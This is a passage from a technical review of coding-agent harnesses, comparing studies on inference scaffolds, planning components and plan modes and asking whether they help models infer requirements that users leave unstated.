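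Even with the procedures, few runs passed every check. Codex did so in 25 of 280 runs, compared with 13 of 280 without them, and Claude's figures were 37 and 25. On ten tasks, Ill and colleagues gave agents the reference code instead of the procedure. The average score was almost the same, but 49 of 100 runs passed every check, compared with 7 of 100 with the procedure. Finished code leaves an agent fewer small decisions to get wrong than written rules do.

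The agents had these gaps because they lacked information, so better inference would not have helped much, and a harness is a sensible way to supply that information. The retry module is different, because a harness could supply that requirement only after somebody had read the logs and understood them.

### A scaffold that estimates what the user left out

A harness might instead add a step just for inference. *AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this in a simulated town with five characters. A user who asks "where is Lin Wei?" may really want to know whether she is free to talk. Her location is in the prompt, but the agent needs a tool call to find out whether she is busy.

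Before any tool call, AURA has the model fill in a structured form. The model restates the literal question, lists needs that might lie behind it, and scores the gap between them from 0 (the literal answer is enough) to 1 (the user needs something else entirely). A fixed rule converts the score into a maximum number of tool calls. For Lin Wei, the model scored the gap at 0.6, which allowed three calls. It stopped after two, once it had learned that she was busy.

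Li and colleagues compared several versions on 25 questions of this kind. Another call to the same model, GPT-4o mini, judged how well each answer covered the unstated need.

| Version | Implicit-need score |
|---|---|
| No tools | 0.216 |
| AURA, with a fixed heuristic setting the gap | 0.368 |
| Plan written from the literal question, then carried out | 0.520 |
| Ordinary tool loop | 0.640 |
| AURA, with the model setting the gap | 0.803 |
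| Private state always looked up | 0.851 |

The heuristic version is an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to see what it contributes. A list of trigger words such as "available" and "mood" set the gap score instead of the model, with everything else unchanged, and the result fell from 0.803 to 0.368. "Where is Lin Wei?" contains none of those words, so the heuristic returned a gap of zero and the agent made no tool calls. The heuristic did much better on questions about what one character believes about another (0.77, against 0.92 for the model), because "thinks" and "believes" were on the list. Li and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from the model's inference, not the scaffolding around it.

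The size of that drop is misleading, though, because much of it came from a bad gate that blocked useful calls. The heuristic version scored well below the ordinary tool loop, which has no inference step but lets the model make up to three calls when it chooses. Compared with that loop, AURA's inference step raised the score by 0.163 on the 25 questions and by only 0.071 on a larger set of 100. Without worked examples in the prompt, the gain on the 25 questions shrank to 0.035, which is indistinguishable from zero.

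The bottom row of the table also complicates the conclusion. An agent that always looked up private state did at least as well as AURA without estimating any gap. Li and colleagues treat this version as a diagnostic because it opens people's private information whether or not the question calls for it. On the 100 questions, the best version of AURA kept the model's gap score but made its calls in a fixed order, and scored 0.827 against 0.804 for the full system. So a fixed routine can replace a good part of the inference when the designer knows where the hidden facts are. In this town they are nearly always in a character's private state, whereas in a software project they could be in any log, test or README.

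Despite AURA's extra coverage, eight human raters judged its answers less accurate than the ordinary loop's, at 3.65 against 3.93 out of 5. AURA also brought no measurable gain on outside benchmarks where the relevant facts were already in the prompt or where the tools couldn't reach them.

### Handing the inference to another program

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIPS, a system that does most of its inference outside the language model. CLIPS helps a person collect gems in a grid of locked doors and coloured keys, or do household jobs such as laying a table. It has to infer the person's goal from what they do and say.

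Ordinary planning starts from a goal and looks for actions. Inverse planning starts from the actions and asks which goal would explain them. For each possible goal $g$, CLIPS uses a planner to work out how someone pursuing $g$ would probably act. It then weighs the goals by Bayes' rule, which in simplified form gives

$$P(g \mid a, u) \propto P(g)\,P(a \mid g)\,P(u \mid g),$$

where $a$ stands for the person's actions so far and $u$ for what they said. CLIPS starts with the same $P(g)$ for every goal, and the planner supplies $P(a \mid g)$. The language model contributes only to $P(u \mid g)$, by estimating how likely a person with a given plan would be to use those words.

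Suppose there are two red keys, one on the way to gem A and one on the way to gem B, and the person asks for "the red key". The words fit both goals equally well. If the person's steps so far are four times as likely for someone heading to A as for someone heading to B, the probability of A rises to 80%. CLIPS then picks the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals, which is probably to fetch the key on the way to A.

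CLIPS replaces the language model's inference, since the model never decides what the person wants. CLIPS inferred goals more accurately than GPT-4V and came close to human raters. GPT-4V is long out of date, so this result doesn't show how CLIPS would compare with current models, but the way CLIPS divides the work doesn't depend on that comparison.

The difficulty is that before CLIPS could start, its designers had to list the possible goals (four gems, or between six and twelve household tasks) and describe formally what every action does. For the checkout, the list would have to include "charge each order once", and whoever wrote that down would already have found the requirement. A language model could draw up the list, but then the model would again have to find the requirement itself. Another problem is that inverse planning infers goals from what the user does, while the missing fact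 here is in the logs.

Kambhampati and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, use an outside program to check the language model's plans. The language model proposes a plan, the verifier tests it against a formal model of the task, and the language model tries again if the plan fails. The verifier is sound, meaning it accepts only plans that reach the stated goal in that formal model. The title's claim that language models can't plan is a judgement on the models of early 2024. The arrangement has held up better than that claim, and a coding agent that reruns a test suite until everything passes is an informal version of it.

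A sound verifier can't catch a requirement missing from the stated goal, because it checks only that goal. Kambhampati and colleagues also see language models as a source of approximate knowledge about the task. A model could supply the missing requirement, but the harness would then depend on the model to come up with it.

### Formal files without a formal reasoner

More recent work has given goal inference back to the language model, even when a formal description of the task is available. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) generated 500 puzzles in five standard planning domains, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. In each puzzle, the robot has been given only some of a person's goals, and the person is mistaken about the starting situation. The language model reads files that describe the possible actions, the real starting state, the state the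 person believes in and the plan the person expects. It must list all the person's goals and no others. In one example, the robot has been given the goal of putting block 5 on block 1, and the model must infer that the person also wants block 3 on block 4 and block 2 in the robot's grip.

The models did this poorly. Qwen3.5-27B identified the exact set of hidden goals in 15% to 56% of the puzzles, depending on the domain, and Gemma-4-26B in 8% to 32%. These are small open models, and frontier models might do much better.

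A conventional planner created the test cases but didn't help the models solve them, though it could have. In these puzzles, every true goal holds at the end of the person's plan as the person imagines it. A short program could therefore run the plan from the imagined starting state and list everything true at the end, and the harness could reject any answer not on the list. The language model would still have to decide which of the remaining facts the person cares about. The study adapts an earlier symbolic method by Mechergui and Sreedharan, in which a planner finds the fewest questions that will settle which goals are missing and the person supplies the goals.

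When Sikes and Sreedharan let the models ask questions, Gemma's success at finding the hidden goals in the block puzzles rose from 18% to 55%. But the simulated person sometimes just listed the goals, which left nothing to infer. Across all the domains, the best prompt without questions still did slightly better, partly because the models added false goals more often after asking. Sikes and Sreedharan also discuss recent work that uses a language model to extract goals from ordinary conversation, and work that combines language models with Bayesian methods to choose informative questions.

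### Who takes the decisive step

| Addition | What it adds | Who works out the unstated requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Interface specifications (Jain) | Information | The author of the specification |
| Tests during the work (Jain) | Checking | The author of the tests |
| Clinical procedures (Ill and colleagues) | Information | The people who set the conventions |
| Gap score (Li and colleagues) | Computation | The model, in an extra call |
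| Inverse planning (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues) | Computation | The planner, choosing among goals that people listed |
| Sound verifier (Kambhampati and colleagues) | Checking | Whoever states the goals |
| Planning files (Sikes and Sreedharan) | Information | The model |

Only inverse planning replaces the model's inference with a program's, and it does so in small worlds with a known list of goals. A harness could also call a second, stronger model, but that model would then have to make the inference, and this approach may not work very well. Foma describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model with 9 billion parameters could consult Claude Opus 4.8 while setting up software. The small model did not improve significantly, even after training meant to teach it to use the adviser, apparently because it didn't know what to ask.

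The best remaining argument for the harness is that people can reuse an inference once somebody has made it. A test that no order is ever charged twice takes one engineer an afternoon to write, and it can then protect every shop that runs it. Many gaps recur. A harness that always loaded a project's contribution guide would probably have caught the missing changelog entry in Jinja, and a standard list of questions about timeouts and duplicates would catch gaps in a fair number of retry modules. How much reuse can help depends on what share of gaps recur, which none of these experiments measured. The rule for Marek's compliance number is specific to one project, so a library of checks written for other companies would not contain it.

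## The case that planning scaffolds are temporary supports

People who hold the third view accept that scaffolds help today, but they expect ordinary progress in models to make them unnecessary before long. Users would then need neither elaborate harnesses nor models specially trained to infer what an instruction leaves out. The checks, procedures and planning prompts in a harness also take work to write and maintain, and a better model can make that work pointless within months.

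### A forecast about plan mode

Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, argued for this view in Y Combinator's interview *Inside Claude Code With Its Creator Boris Cherny* (17 February 2026). According to an automatic transcript by Versolexis, he said that scaffolding might improve performance by 10–20% in some domains, but that the next model essentially wipes out the gain. A team can keep rebuilding its scaffolding, or it can wait a couple of months and probably get the same improvement from a new model. Cherny's team keeps a framed copy of "The Bitter Lesson" on the wall, a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise.

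Cherny said that plan mode "probably has a limited lifespan", which is vaguer than the one-month forecast a host made. When a host asked whether, in six months, the model might decide for itself how many helper agents to use on a hard problem, Cherny answered "Maybe in a month." A host followed up with "No more need for plan mode in a month", although Versolexis's transcript attributes that line to Cherny in one of the two places where it appears. Claude Code still had plan mode ten months later. Cherny had also expected the terminal version of Claude Code to last about three months, and admitted to being a poor forecaster on that subject.

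One reason Cherny gave is that plan mode does very little beyond adding one sentence to the prompt that asks the model not to code yet, though Ronacher had found much more added text two months earlier. Another is that Claude Code had begun to enter plan mode without being asked. If that works well, users will stop turning on plan mode, but the model will still be planning.

Cherny nevertheless started about 80% of sessions in plan mode. Earlier models had needed supervision both before and after the plan was ready. With Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Cherny supervised only until the plan was good, and the model then carried it out correctly almost every time. A person still had to correct the plan, and any unstated requirement would have to come up at that stage. Cherny thought this supervision might be the next to become unnecessary.

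The claim that a new model "wipes out" a scaffold's gain can mean two things. Write $m$ for the old model and $m'$ for the new one, with $s$ and $0$ again standing for the harness with and without the scaffold. It may mean that the new model alone beats the old model with the scaffold:

$$P(m',0) > P(m,s).$$

Or it may mean that the scaffold adds nothing to the new model:

$$P(m',s) \approx P(m',0).$$

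Suppose a scaffold raises an old model's score from 50% to 60%, and a new model scores 70% without it. Waiting for the new model would have been better than building the scaffold. But if the scaffold raises the new model's score to 78%, removing it would be a mistake. A scaffold is temporary only if its benefit disappears, and testing that requires running the new model with and without it.

### What Anthropic removed and what it kept

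Anthropic did roughly this, informally, with its harness for building whole applications. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. A generator wrote the code in sprints, one feature at a time, and an evaluator clicked through the running application and reported bugs. The engineer who built the harness held that every component "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own". The engineer removed the context resets that Sonnet 4.5 had needed when Opus 4.5 arrived, then removed the sprints with Opus 4.6 and moved the evaluator to the end of the run. The evaluator wasted money on tasks that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone, but it still caught real problems on harder ones.

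The planner stayed in the harness because, without it, the generator started building before it had worked out a specification and produced applications with fewer features. In an earlier test with Opus 4.5, the planner had turned a one-sentence request for a retro game maker into a specification with 16 features. The full harness cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent, but its game was playable, while characters in the single agent's game did not respond to the controls.

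The planner's survival is awkward for the third view, because of all the components it comes closest to supplying what the user left out. But its additions, such as music and shareable links, were features a user might like rather than requirements the project had fixed. Its prompt also included an instruction to be ambitious. The harness still missed at least one thing users would need. The finished application didn't make it clear that they had to create characters before they could fill a level. The engineer had to discover this by trial and error, and attributed the problem to the model's weak product intuition. All of this evidence rests on one person's judgement of a few runs.

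Anthropic's later article *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes the old context resets as "dead weight" that can hold a better model back. It also gives cost, security and the user's experience as reasons for structure that have nothing to do with a model's weaknesses. Those reasons could justify keeping a plan mode, since someone about to let an agent change thirty files may want to read the plan first, however good the model is.

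The same article describes a scaffold that became more useful as models improved. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, the harness let the model summarise its history when the context window filled up. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however much summarising the harness allowed. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. The summaries help only if the model is good at choosing what to keep. A plan is also something the model writes for itself, so better models won't necessarily get less out of it.

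Some old scaffolding seems to get in the way. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Thariq Shihipar and Cat Wu of Anthropic explain that they cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80% for the newest models and kept the full version for older ones. An instruction such as "always verify" had been right perhaps nine times in ten, and the newer models could handle the remaining cases better without it. According to OpenAI's guidance for GPT-5.6, which Willison also quotes, leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal coding evaluations and used 41–66% fewer tokens.

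Another of Wu's remarks counts against part of the third view. Wu said users should try to be specific, but "even when you're not specific, we teach Claude to make good assumptions". If so, what looks to users like general progress may partly come from deliberate training in handling incomplete requests. The developer still has to work on the problem, even if users may be able to wait for the next model.

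### Planning switched on and off

The most careful test of the claim is by Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. They built one harness and switched its planning component on or off while keeping the rest the same. With planning on, the harness prompts the model to write a plan before it acts, gives it a tool for updating the plan, and shows it the current plan at every turn. With planning off, the harness does none of this, although the model can still plan in its own reasoning. This scaffold is simpler than a plan mode because it has no read-only phase and no user for the model to question.

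The models tested were Nvidia's Nemotron-3 in three sizes, with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters, and Mistral-Medium-3.5, with 128 billion. SWE-Bench Verified has 500 real issues from Python projects on GitHub, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks to complete on a command line. Each table cell gives the result without planning, then with it. Costs are averages per task.

| Model | SWE-Bench success | SWE-Bench cost | Terminal-Bench success | Terminal-Bench cost |
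|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% → 25.2% | $0.02 → $0.09 | 9.0% → 13.5% | $0.08 → $0.14 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% → 44.0% | $0.25 → $0.34 | 28.1% → 28.1% | $0.38 → $0.28 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% → 65.8% | $3.31 → $2.33 | 46.1% → 44.9% | $2.52 → $2.43 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 69.0% → 68.6% | $4.65 → $3.14 | 39.3% → 37.1% | $3.71 → $2.22 |

Planning nearly doubled the smallest model's success on SWE-Bench, and this was the only statistically significant change in success. The two strongest models did slightly worse with planning on both benchmarks. On SWE-Bench, they also cost about 30% less.

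Fan and colleagues looked through the runs to see why. Without planning, the 30B model tended to stop early. Its median SWE-Bench run lasted 5 turns, and 68.6% of runs ended without an edit, mostly while the model was still looking for the relevant code. With planning, the median run lasted 40 turns and 27.8% ended without an edit.

One can go a step further with these figures. A run that edits nothing can't fix an issue, so the success rate is the share of runs that make an edit multiplied by the share of those runs that succeed:

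$$0.314 \times 0.43 \approx 0.136 \quad \text{without planning},$$

$$0.722 \times 0.35 \approx 0.252 \quad \text{with planning}.$$

The whole gain came from more runs reaching an edit. Among the runs that did, the model succeeded less often with planning than without, perhaps because the additional runs included harder issues. The scaffold supplied a disposition to persist, but there is no sign that it improved the model's judgement about what to change.

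Planning also did not substitute for a stronger model. The unaided 550B model scored 54.2 points higher than the unaided 30B model, and planning closed 11.6 points of that gap, or about a fifth.

The strong models, by contrast, nearly always made an edit but then kept checking it for a long time. Planning cut the 550B model's median SWE-Bench run from 108 turns to 74, and Mistral's from 68 to 53, mostly by reducing the checks after the edit. Fan and colleagues call those checks redundant, since success hardly fell without them. But they ran each task only once per setting, so a small real loss in success is possible.

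The 120B model fits this pattern less neatly. On SWE-Bench, planning raised its cost by about a third, and the share of its runs that ended without an edit rose from 15.6% to 24.4%. The benefit had already disappeared by 120B rather than shrinking gradually with size, and the scaffold may have been slightly harmful at that point.

These results support the third view in both senses of "wiped out". The 120B model without planning easily beat the 30B model with it, and planning didn't measurably raise the success of any of the three larger models. But the study compares models of different sizes, whereas Cherny was talking about successive releases. Developers will presumably keep using small models because they are cheap, and a scaffold that the largest models no longer need could remain useful for small ones for years. The study also used only one planning prompt, so a better one might have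 helped the larger models.

### Ready-made tools or a bare shell

Fan and colleagues also removed the harness's dedicated tools for reading, searching and editing files, leaving the model a plain command line, or shell. The 30B model's success on SWE-Bench fell from 25.2% to 10.2%. It kept calling the missing tools it had learned in training, and 66% of its Terminal-Bench runs ended that way. The 550B model's success on SWE-Bench rose from 65.8% to 69.4% at about half the cost, because it could combine several operations in one command. Shihipar told Willison that Anthropic also removed the dedicated search tools from Claude Code in favour of shell commands.

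Mistral is the exception. With all the tools, it had the highest success rate of the four models on SWE-Bench, at 68.6%. With only a shell, its rate dropped to 45.4%, and about a third of its runs never edited a file. On Terminal-Bench, where it already did most of its work through the shell, it gained 6.7 points without the other tools. So a generally strong model can still depend on a particular scaffold if its training has accustomed it to one. However, removing the tools also removed some automatic checks and changed the instructions, so the tools may not account for the whole difference.

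### Planning as a way to save tokens

Even if planning no longer helps a strong model succeed, it may still make success cheaper. *FlowPlan* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026) adds a scaffold designed for this purpose to Claude Code. The scaffold represents each function as a graph, for example a graph of the routes execution can take through the code. The agent finds the fault on the graph and writes its plan as a change to the graph, such as a new condition before a step. After the agent edits the code, the harness rebuilds the graph and checks that it contains the planned change.

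In one example, ordinary Claude Code and FlowPlan both found the right file on their second call to the model. Claude Code then made 27 more calls before its first edit and another 21 to test and recheck its work. It fixed the issue in 50 calls and 2.70 million tokens, while FlowPlan needed 17 calls and 0.53 million tokens.

Sepidband and colleagues tested two models on three benchmarks. The share of issues resolved did not change significantly in any of the six combinations. Token use fell in all six, and the drop was significant in five. The ranges below cover the two kinds of graph they tried.

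| Benchmark | Claude Haiku 4.5, tokens relative to ordinary Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5, tokens relative to ordinary Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.46–0.47 | 0.72–0.76 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.32–0.35 | 0.73–0.74 |
| SecBench (security fixes) | 0.68–0.74 | 0.92–0.94 |

Planning saved less with Sonnet 5, the stronger model, on every benchmark, so even the cost advantage may fade as models improve. Fan and colleagues' weakest model, a 30B model, cost more to run with planning, but it did too little work without a plan, whereas Haiku did too much. On SWE-bench Pro, ordinary Claude Code with Haiku used 3.7 million tokens per issue, about two-thirds of them after its first substantial edit. In both studies, planning saved money when it stopped a model from rechecking finished work.

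FlowPlan's check compares the edit with the plan, so it can't catch a requirement that the plan omits. A sound verifier has the same limit. The agent could still notice the omission using its ordinary tools, but the scaffold is meant to make the agent stop sooner.

### Strong models in a generic harness

The models used by Fan and colleagues and in FlowPlan are some way behind the best of late 2026. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, a blog post by micjm (2026), covers newer models by reanalysing data from Ramp, a financial software company. Ramp had run coding agents both in their own harnesses and in a generic one that offered only a shell. The post compares how much each model's performance dropped in the generic harness with its score on a general intelligence index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and lists the three largest and three smallest drops.

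| Model | Intelligence index | Own harness | Generic harness | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |

Across all 13 models, the more intelligent ones tended to lose less ($p = 0.051$, $R^2 = 0.304$), but this is weak evidence. With so few models, the data are compatible with any correlation from roughly zero to 0.85. micjm reports running the test only once, but noticed the pattern in Ramp's chart before testing it on the same numbers, so the p-value makes the result look stronger than it is.

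The chart may also reflect differences between companies. Both Claude models did well in the generic harness and both GPT models in the table did badly, and Claude Code has relied on shell commands from the start. GPT-6.1 Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8, though their intelligence scores are almost the same. A reanalysis based on a chart can't determine whether company differences explain the results, because it lacks the results for individual tasks. It is reasonable evidence that Fable 5.2 lost almost nothing, but not evidence for a general law. Jain's GPT-6 Sol is a similar example, since it passed every test with or without a harness.

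However, *How good is your harness?*, a statistical analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0 results, found that choosing the best harness gained about as much as choosing the best model. Native harnesses also differ from a bare shell in much more than planning, so even if the Ramp result were solid, it would be weak evidence about plan modes in particular.

### Tasks that already state the requirements

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks whose descriptions include most of the requirements. When OpenAI and the original benchmark's creators made SWE-Bench Verified in 2024, they had software developers screen out issues with descriptions that were too vague. This made the benchmark a fairer test of coding, but it also removed many of the specification gaps. The experiments show that strong models no longer need help with execution: persisting, finding the code, using the tools and knowing when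 to stop. They don't show whether general progress also narrows the specification gap.

Developers could make the same mistake when deciding what to remove from a harness. Wu told Willison that the Claude Code team's tests mainly start from "a complete definition of a task and the full codebase". A component that helped only with incomplete requests would look useless on those tests. The team is also building tests from users' complaints, which might catch some of these cases.

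The savings from planning may not extend to incomplete requests either. In TiGanEval, models seemed to find unstated requirements largely by running into failures. Planning saves money mainly by cutting the checks after an edit, which is when such failures would appear. On SWE-Bench those checks looked redundant because the issue had already described the correct behaviour. For the retry module, one more replay of the payment records might reveal the double charge.

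## Whether planning before acting uncovers unstated requirements

Liu and colleagues used TiGanEval to test whether a plan mode helps a model notice what the user left out, which tests on fully specified tasks can't show. They kept the Partial condition, in which the owner's message omits at least three of the five requirements, and added a plan mode for three of their eight frontier models.

### The plan-mode experiment

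The harness withholds the editing and submission tools until the agent saves its plan by calling write_plan. Before then, the agent can list and read files, replay the project's recorded runs, run scripts in a sandbox and question the owner. The agent's instructions are to investigate until it can write a plan "that accomplishes what the project requires", which is broader than what the owner asked for. The plan must list every change by file, with a reason for each and a way to check it against the project's records.

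The agent then gets a second, much shorter prompt with instructions to make the edits in the plan, validate each one as planned and deliver once. The two phases share a budget of 120 turns and 360 tool calls.

The table compares the first delivery under ordinary Partial with the delivery under plan mode. The counts follow from the percentages, since there are 64 tasks and 320 requirements.

| Model | Score (%) | Requirements met | Success (%) | Tasks completed |
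|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 41.6 → 45.9 | 133 → 147 | 3.1 → 3.1 | 2 → 2 |
| Kimi-K3 | 68.8 → 55.3 | 220 → 177 | 21.9 → 17.2 | 14 → 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 66.3 → 55.0 | 212 → 176 | 25.0 → 21.9 | 16 → 14 |

Success didn't rise with plan mode for any of the three models, and the two small declines could easily be chance. Together, the models completed the task in 32 of 192 runs without plan mode and in 27 of 192 with it. If the runs are treated as independent, the true change could be anything from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 5. With the full specification, the same models completed 139 of 192 runs, so even a 5-point gain would close less than a tenth of the gap. This plan mode therefore did not come close to making up for the models' failure to infer unstated requirements.

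Score is the more sensitive measure, and the models differ on it. Luna gained 4.3 points in plan mode, but most of that gain may be noise. When Liu and colleagues ran Luna's ordinary Partial condition three times, it averaged 44.7 with a standard deviation of 2.7, so the plan-mode score of 45.9 is only 1.2 points above its usual level. DeepSeek's loss is much larger than its run-to-run variation. Its three ordinary runs averaged 64.8 with a standard deviation of 1.3, and plan mode scored 9.8 points lower. Kimi's baseline was not repeated, but its loss of 13.5 points is larger still, and no standard deviation in the repeated runs exceeded 4.3.

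### How much of the gap it closed

A useful way to put these results on one scale is gap closure. It divides the change that the scaffold produces by the change that a complete instruction produces:

$$G = \frac{S_{\text{plan}} - S_{\text{Partial}}}{S_{\text{Full}} - S_{\text{Partial}}},$$

where each $S$ is a Score at the first delivery, and $S_{\text{plan}}$ is the Score with the partial instruction and plan mode. A value of 1 would mean that plan mode fully made up for the missing requirements, 0 that it made no difference, and a negative value that it made things worse.

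| Model | Calculation | Gap closure | With averages of repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 4.3 / 42.5 | 10% | 3% |
| Kimi-K3 | −13.5 / 23.4 | −58% | not available |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | −11.3 / 28.1 | −40% | −34% |

Kimi's figure looks the most dramatic partly because Kimi started with the smallest gap. With plan mode, Kimi failed a net 43 more requirements than without it, while DeepSeek failed a net 36 more.

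Gap closure cannot distinguish a general drop in performance from a problem with incomplete instructions, because Liu and colleagues tested plan mode only with the partial instruction. DeepSeek's gap closure of −40% would be the same in either case. If plan mode would also have cut DeepSeek's Full Score by 11.3 points, from 94.4 to 83.1, then it made DeepSeek worse at the work in general, perhaps by splitting the work awkwardly in two, without changing its inference. If the Full Score would have stayed at 94.4, the loss came from how plan mode handles an incomplete instruction.

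Some indirect evidence suggests that planning generally lowers success only modestly. On fully specified tasks, it lowered success by at most 2.6 points for the three larger models that Fan and colleagues tested. But their models could update the plan throughout and saw the current version at every turn, whereas TiGanEval's agents wrote a plan once and then carried it out. Fan and colleagues also caution that they measured one persistent planning scaffold, not planning as a way of reasoning, and the same caution applies here.

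### Why two models did worse

Liu and colleagues looked through the runs and found that the planning agent often stopped exploring too early and wrote a plan without inferring all the requirements. The execution phase then carried out a plan for only part of the task. They do not say how often this happened.

This explains why plan mode failed to help. To explain why it hurt, we must also assume that ordinary agents keep discovering requirements after planning agents stop. That is plausible, because an ordinary agent edits the code, replays a recorded run and sometimes sees its own version break. A planning agent can only replay the project as it found it or try out an idea in a sandboxed script. If models find requirements mostly by running into failures, a phase that forbids edits removes many of those failures. Losses should then be larger on software tasks, where a replay shows the violation,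 than on research tasks, where it usually doesn't. Liu and colleagues report plan mode results only for all 64 tasks together, so this can't be tested with their figures.

Luna's run on Marek's configuration checker, without plan mode, suggests that it needed a reason to open the ledger records it had skipped, rather than more time to look around. Before its first delivery, it read eight files, replayed some of the records and ran six experiments, but met only the requirement Marek had stated. It consulted the remaining records after he complained about duplicate rows. Luna had done roughly what an instruction to investigate first would have required before he complained.

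The execution prompt may also be part of the cause. Unlike the planning prompt, it leaves out the advice that the owner's messages are evidence, and it directs the agent to the edits in the plan. TiGanEval's models are very sensitive to this kind of wording, as the gap between Literal and Partial shows. DeepSeek scored 50.3 under Literal, 55.0 with plan mode and 66.3 under Partial, and Kimi scored 34.7, 55.3 and 68.8. With plan mode, both seem to have gone part of the way back to literal execution, but of their own plan instead of the owner's request. Luna doesn't fit this explanation, since it scored no worse with plan mode than without. Putting the missing sentences back into the execution prompt would be an easy way to test it.

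Another possible explanation is that some agents never left the planning phase. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes another coding agent whose designers dropped a plan mode that switched the main agent between states, because the agent sometimes failed to leave the read-only state. A separate agent without editing tools now writes the plan, which the user approves or sends back. In TiGanEval, an agent that never calls write_plan can't edit anything, and the project as supplied meets none of the five requirements, so the run would score zero. About a dozen such runs out of 64 would account for Kimi's entire loss. The finding that agents left planning too early counts against this explanation, but ruling it out would require knowing how many runs ended in the planning phase.

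Two of the three models did worse in plan mode than as ordinary Partial agents. The planning agents had one delivery instead of four, which should have favoured plan mode by giving them a strong reason to be thorough.

The experiment also leaves out the person who normally reads the plan. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), which describes a plan mode for Microsoft Excel, presents the user's review as a chance to catch incorrect assumptions early. However, TiGanEval's owners hold some of those assumptions themselves.

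TiGanEval states in its abstract that a plan-mode harness cannot compensate for the missing ability. That claim is too broad for an experiment with three models and one pair of prompts. Elsewhere the paper limits the claim to "a simple plan-mode design", which is much closer to the evidence, and lists a wider exploration of harness designs as future work. The ordinary Partial prompt also already advises the agent to investigate, so the experiment measures only what a separate planning phase adds to that advice. An agent without the advice might gain more from a planning phase.

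### A vendor's comparison with Claude Code

None of the three models comes from Anthropic, whose plan mode is among the best known. Runpod Labs' *is plan mode worth it?*, an undated test by a cloud-computing company, covers Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Runpod ran each of 22 tasks five times in each of three modes. Many of the tasks were in well-known open-source projects. In the first mode, Claude worked directly from the task prompt. In the second, it planned with tools that could only read files, then continued in the same session with full permissions. In the third, it saved the plan to a file, and a fresh session carried it out.

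Averaged over the 22 tasks, the three modes are practically identical.

| Mode | Average score | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| No planning phase | 86.9 | $1.19 |
| Plan, then continue | 86.9 | $2.64 |
| Plan, then start afresh | 86.8 | $2.65 |

Planning cost about 2.2 times as much and did not improve results on average. Clearing the conversation also made no difference, so whatever Claude had read but left out of the plan was either unimportant or easy to find again.

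With planning in the same session, the score rose on six tasks, fell on eleven and stayed the same on five. The three tasks with the lowest scores in the first mode all improved: rate limiting for FastAPI went from 41 to 59, a chat template for llama.cpp from 56 to 66, and a noise scheduler for diffusers from 62 to 68. Planning may help where working straight from the prompt goes badly, though tasks picked for their low scores tend to do better on a second try anyway. The scores also don't show whether an unstated requirement was the problem. Five of the 22 tasks scored 100 in the first mode, so planning could not raise their scores. This was a small test by a vendor, and it supports TiGanEval's result only in that plan mode again produced no general improvement.

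### What a good plan contributes

Plans can still be useful. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) isolated the effect of a plan's content using τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline and uses tools to change orders or bookings. A hidden check tests whether the agent did the right thing.

In one condition, the harness gave the agent a plan that a person had written in advance for that task, with its subgoals in dependency order. In another, it gave the agent the same number of words from the shop's policy, randomly shuffled and also labelled as a plan. Because the length and label were the same, the difference between the conditions should mostly reflect the plan's content.

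Across 265 matched pairs of runs with four models, the real plans raised success by 7.17 percentage points over shuffled text (90% interval 1.15 to 13.36), a net gain of 19 successes. The shuffled text did not measurably lower success compared with no text, so the gain did not arise merely because nonsense confused the agents. The gain was 13.0 points on the more complex tasks and 2.1 on the simpler ones. This is reasonable evidence that the right plan helps, but it is not especially robust, since the interval includes zero if one leaves out either DeepSeek Flash or Qwen.

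It is unclear where the right plan comes from. There is no record of what the person who wrote these plans could see while writing them. If the writer knew the reference solution, part of the gain may come from revealing the answer. Even if the writer didn't know it, a person still worked out the plan, much as clinicians had reviewed the written procedures that helped agents with hospital data.

Zhang and colleagues also had models write their own plans. Qwen did 17 points better with its own plans than with the shuffled text, and about as well as with the prewritten plans. The other three models tended to do worse with their own plans than with the prewritten ones, though chance could explain those differences. Qwen's result shows that a model can sometimes write a plan that helps it, but not that it could find a requirement nobody had stated. The shop's policy is written down and the customer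 is there to say what they want, so a plan in this setting mainly organises known requirements.

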